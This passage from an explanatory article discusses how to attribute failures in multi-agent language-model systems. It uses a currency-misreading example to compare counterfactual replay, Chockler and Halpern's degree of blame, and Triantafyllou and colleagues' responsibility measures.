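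The figure also doesn't mean that counterfactual replay would explain only one failure in nine, because Naagarajan and Streif tested whether perfect actions could still save the task, while replay tests whether the same agent would save it. In the camera run, perfect actions could have saved the task at any point before the planner sent its answer, so their method would find no decisive step before the last one. Replaying step 4 would still show that the researcher's report made failure much more likely.

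Omissions can also be easy to repair by replay. The investigator replaces the handover, or the final message that declares the task complete, with the missing action. In *ReplayRCA*, models chose the last step of the run in 117 diagnoses, typically because one action was missing at the end, and 90% of those corrections succeeded.

Omissions are much harder to trace to a single step. If an agent never sends a required e-mail, the investigator can insert the e-mail at step 20, 30 or 43, and each insertion may rescue the run. The earliest-step rule would then select the first step at which the agent had enough information to write the e-mail, even if it was reasonable to wait. For these failures, it is more accurate to report the missing action and the range of steps at which adding it works.

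### Causing a failure and being responsible for it

In the camera run, correcting any of three agents' steps can rescue the run, but the agents had very different information:

| Step | What the agent could see | Was the action reasonable? |
|---|---|---|
| 4, the researcher's report | Shop B's page with the dollar sign | No, the right price was on the page |
| 7, the analyst's verdict | Two prices in euros | Yes, the verdict follows from the figures |
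| 9, the checker's approval | The draft and the report, with the option to open the page | It depends on what its instructions asked it to check |

All three steps pass the replay test, so the test can't separate the researcher from the analyst. Triantafyllou and colleagues explicitly distinguish cause from responsibility. They identify the actions that were critical for an outcome as its actual causes, then measure how far each agent is responsible for it. They study agents that each see only part of the situation, and they summarize what an agent has observed and done so far as its "information state".

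Chockler and Halpern account for what an agent knew with a separate measure, the degree of blame, which is the responsibility the agent should have expected to bear given what it believed. Suppose the dollar sign on shop B's page was faint, and the researcher thought there was a 20% chance that the price was in dollars. If so, the report would be wrong and the researcher's degree of responsibility would be 1. If not, there would be no failure and its degree of responsibility would be 0. Its degree of blame is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. With a clear dollar sign, it would be close to 1. The analyst had no reason to doubt the figures, so its degree of blame would be close to 0.

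It isn't obvious what a language model believes, so the 20% would be hard to justify for AI agents. An investigator can more easily establish what was in the agent's history and instructions. Replay can help with this. If the researcher's model almost always misreads the page when it samples the step again, the developer's choice of model or instructions is a better target than one unlucky report.

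Chockler and Halpern's formula for responsibility can also make an error look less serious when an agent repeats it. Suppose the researcher sends the wrong price to three colleagues, and the run succeeds only if all three messages are right. The formula gives each message a degree of responsibility of 1/3, because the other two have to change before correcting it makes the run succeed. A single wrong message would have a degree of 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose measures that prevent an agent from lowering its own responsibility by adding to the number of its actions that would have to change. Their measures also take into account how many of the causes an agent took part in.

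Correcting the Goofspiel results for causes that violated the conditions changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a total of up to 50% to 112%, depending on the measure. The results also depend on the assumption of Gumbel noise.

An investigator can use replays to test whether the checker's approval affected the outcome, and whether the checker would have caught the error if told to open every source page. The replays can't show whether the developer should have included that instruction, because they contain no evidence about the two things this depends on, how harmful a wrong answer was and how foreseeable the mistake was.
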